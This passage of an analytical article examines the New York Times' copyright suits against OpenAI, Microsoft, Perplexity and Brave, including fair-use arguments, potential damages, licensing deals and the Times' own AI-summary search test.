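The most important case is the one against OpenAI and Microsoft, which depends on fair use, a rule in US law that allows some copying without permission. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much the defendant copied and the effect on the market for the original. In September 2026 both sides asked Judge Stein for summary judgment, a decision without a trial. The Times argues that OpenAI and Microsoft copied its work to build commercial substitutes for it, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). OpenAI replies that nobody owns facts and that its models use them to write something new. The US Justice Department has filed a brief supporting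 OpenAI. If Stein doesn't decide the case, a trial could follow in 2027.

OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for word-for-word copies of the publishers' articles and found 24. Another of its experts found that people who started using ChatGPT didn't visit the publishers' sites any less as a result. OpenAI also points to the Times's growing revenue and record number of subscribers. The publishers' experts dispute the traffic study, though OpenAI says they haven't produced one of their own. All this comes from OpenAI's own brief, and the public version blacks out many of the details.

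The first of those findings has little bearing on summaries, because a chatbot can replace an article without copying a sentence of it. This may be the hardest part of the case for the Times. A reader who gets the day's news from ChatGPT may not need the newspaper, but copyright protects the way a journalist wrote the story, not the facts in it.

The judge could also treat training differently from retrieval. In October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked to file a brief supporting neither side. According to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026), the brief accepts that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use but argues that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably isn't. A ruling along those lines would let AI companies train on old articles for free but require them to get permission to reproduce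 new ones. That would suit publishers who want to charge for access, since news is valuable mostly while it's new.

The five groups of news publishers suing OpenAI and Microsoft claim more than 10.8 million works between them and want damages for each article. At the ordinary US legal minimum of $750 per work, damages would total about $8.1 billion. The court could reject many of the claims or count the works differently, so this figure indicates what is at stake but is not a forecast.

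The Perplexity case concerns search more directly. The Times accuses Perplexity of copying millions of articles, including paywalled ones, and of marketing itself as a replacement with the slogan "skip the links", according to Bloomberg Government's *News Outlets’ Perplexity AI Suits Strike at Existential Threat* (2026). In April, Perplexity asked the judge to dismiss several claims. It argued that the Times and the Chicago Tribune, which is also suing, had identified infringing answers for almost none of the works they listed, according to MLex's *Perplexity AI moves to dismiss LLM output claims* (2026). The newspapers replied in May that Perplexity couldn't blame its users for what its own system generated.

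The Brave suit involves a stronger barrier than robots.txt. The newspapers say that a setting in Brave's browser gets around their paywalls, and that this breaks the same law Ziff Davis relied on. They may have a better chance than Ziff Davis did, because a paywall stops people from reading. They also want the money Brave earned by blocking their advertisements and selling its own, a claim they say doesn't depend on copying. Stein had thrown out a related claim by Ziff Davis because federal copyright law already covered it, and the newspapers may be trying to avoid the same result.

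The Amazon deal shows that the Times doesn't object to AI companies using its journalism if they pay. The multi-year agreement, announced in May 2025, lets Amazon show summaries and short excerpts of Times articles in products such as its Alexa assistant, and train its own models on the articles. The deal may also help the Times in court, because it is evidence of a market for the sort of use OpenAI made without paying.

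In a speech to the World News Media Congress in Marseille on 1 June 2026, A. G. Sulzberger, the newspaper's publisher, accused AI companies of "a brazen theft of intellectual property" and said they "strip-mine news websites without permission or compensation", as quoted in MediaPost's *'NYT's' Sulzberger Warns AI Giants Are Harming Journalism* (2026). The Nation (2026) reported that he named Google, Meta and OpenAI and called on news organisations to resist together. Its article expressed surprise at how little reaction he got.

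Part of the explanation may be that many of the companies Sulzberger was asking for help had already made deals with AI companies. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* lists more than 20 publications as partners, including Axios, The Atlantic, Hearst and News Corp. Also, few publishers can afford years in court. The Brave suit suggests that Sulzberger meant what he said, but the Times's partners in that suit, the Chicago Tribune, the New York Daily News and the Orlando Sentinel, were already suing OpenAI alongside the Times.

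### Does the search test undercut the lawsuits?

OpenAI calls the lawsuit inconsistent with the Times's own use of AI. It says the newspaper uses OpenAI's models through an internal tool called ChatExplorer, and that AI helped with a Pulitzer-winning story. Someone could make the same objection to the search page, which uses AI to summarise the archive the Times is trying to protect.

This argument is legally weak. The lawsuits are about copying without permission, and the Times doesn't need permission to copy articles it owns. Whether OpenAI's copying was fair depends on what OpenAI did. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles evidence disputes in the case, applied this principle in November 2024 when she denied OpenAI's request for documents about the newspaper's own use of AI. Wang wrote that the case "is not a referendum on the benefits of Gen AI", as quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's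 *Magistrate Judge Wang denies OpenAI’s discovery motion* (2024). In September 2025, Wang also denied OpenAI and Microsoft the logs of ChatExplorer, the Times's AI tool, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Denied Request to Obtain New York Times’ AI Tool Logs* (2025).

Wang's orders decided only what evidence OpenAI could demand, and in its September brief OpenAI still mentions the newspaper's use of AI. But the reasoning in the orders would apply equally to the search page.

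The Times can't assume that it owns every article it has printed, so it needs to be sure that it has the rights to everything its search tool summarises. In *New York Times Co. v. Tasini* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that the Times and other publishers had infringed freelancers' copyrights by putting their articles into electronic databases without permission. Contracts have changed since then, and a short summary of a freelancer's article may raise no copyright problem.

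The claim that AI answers replace articles sounds awkward for the Times. MLex's *News publishers move for judgment against Microsoft, OpenAI in US copyright case* (2026) reports that the publishers' September motion quoted Microsoft's lawyer as saying that chatbots "are actually designed to answer your question" instead of giving a list of links. That also fairly describes the summaries the Times has added to its search page. But the Times keeps the subscription money when its own summary satisfies a subscriber, and it may get nothing when ChatGPT answers the same person's question instead.

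The test could produce evidence on whether summaries replace journalism, as the newspaper argues. If readers who saw summaries opened far fewer articles, that would support the newspaper's argument. If they opened just as many, the results could help OpenAI, though it probably won't get access to them, given Wang's earlier decisions.

The Times also accuses Perplexity of damaging its trademarks by showing made-up statements next to the Times's name, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Times Sues Perplexity AI for ‘Illegal’ Copying of Content* (2025). That claim should worry the Times's own product team. The Times can't infringe its own trademark, but if such statements do enough harm to justify a lawsuit, they would do at least as much on its own search page, where readers would have better reason to believe them.

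The fairest criticism concerns the model used for the page, which the Times has not named. If its maker trained it on other people's journalism without paying, the Times would be benefiting from the practice that Sulzberger calls theft. That would embarrass the Times, though it wouldn't give OpenAI a defence. The Times could answer the criticism by naming the model and explaining what its maker had licensed.

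### Does the test belong to this shift?

The search page could be half of a larger plan to give people a better product on the Times's own site and block AI crawlers unless their operators pay. This is an interpretation, since Tani's report on the test doesn't mention agent-readable pages and Digiday's articles on those pages don't mention the test.

The facts fit the interpretation fairly well. Kopit Levien's stated aim of relying less on intermediaries would explain why the Times blocks AI crawlers, has licensed its articles to Amazon and is now offering AI summaries to its own visitors. But each also has a simpler explanation. The Times was already blocking crawlers more than two years before the test, and its employees wanted a better search because the old one was poor. The Washington Post and the Financial Times built similar tools in 2024, well before the current experiments with separate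 pages for agents.

The unnamed executive testing WebMCP told Digiday that a standard way of connecting web pages to AI systems would also help the publisher's own AI tools, including those for readers. A search page and an outside agent both need clean text with a reliable date, author and section, so a publisher could prepare its archive once for both.

The Times probably had less need of this than most publishers, because its ordinary search and Echo already worked with the archive. It could have built the new page without making anything for outside bots. A publisher with a disorderly archive would gain more. If the Times built a system like Time's, which gives approved or paying bots their own copy of each article, that would be better evidence of a single plan.

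The search page may not keep human readers and AI separate, because a subscriber's AI agent could log in, enter a query and read the summary for the subscriber. If the agent then shortened the summary, two models would have rewritten the article, and the subscriber might never see the links that the Times put beside the original summary.
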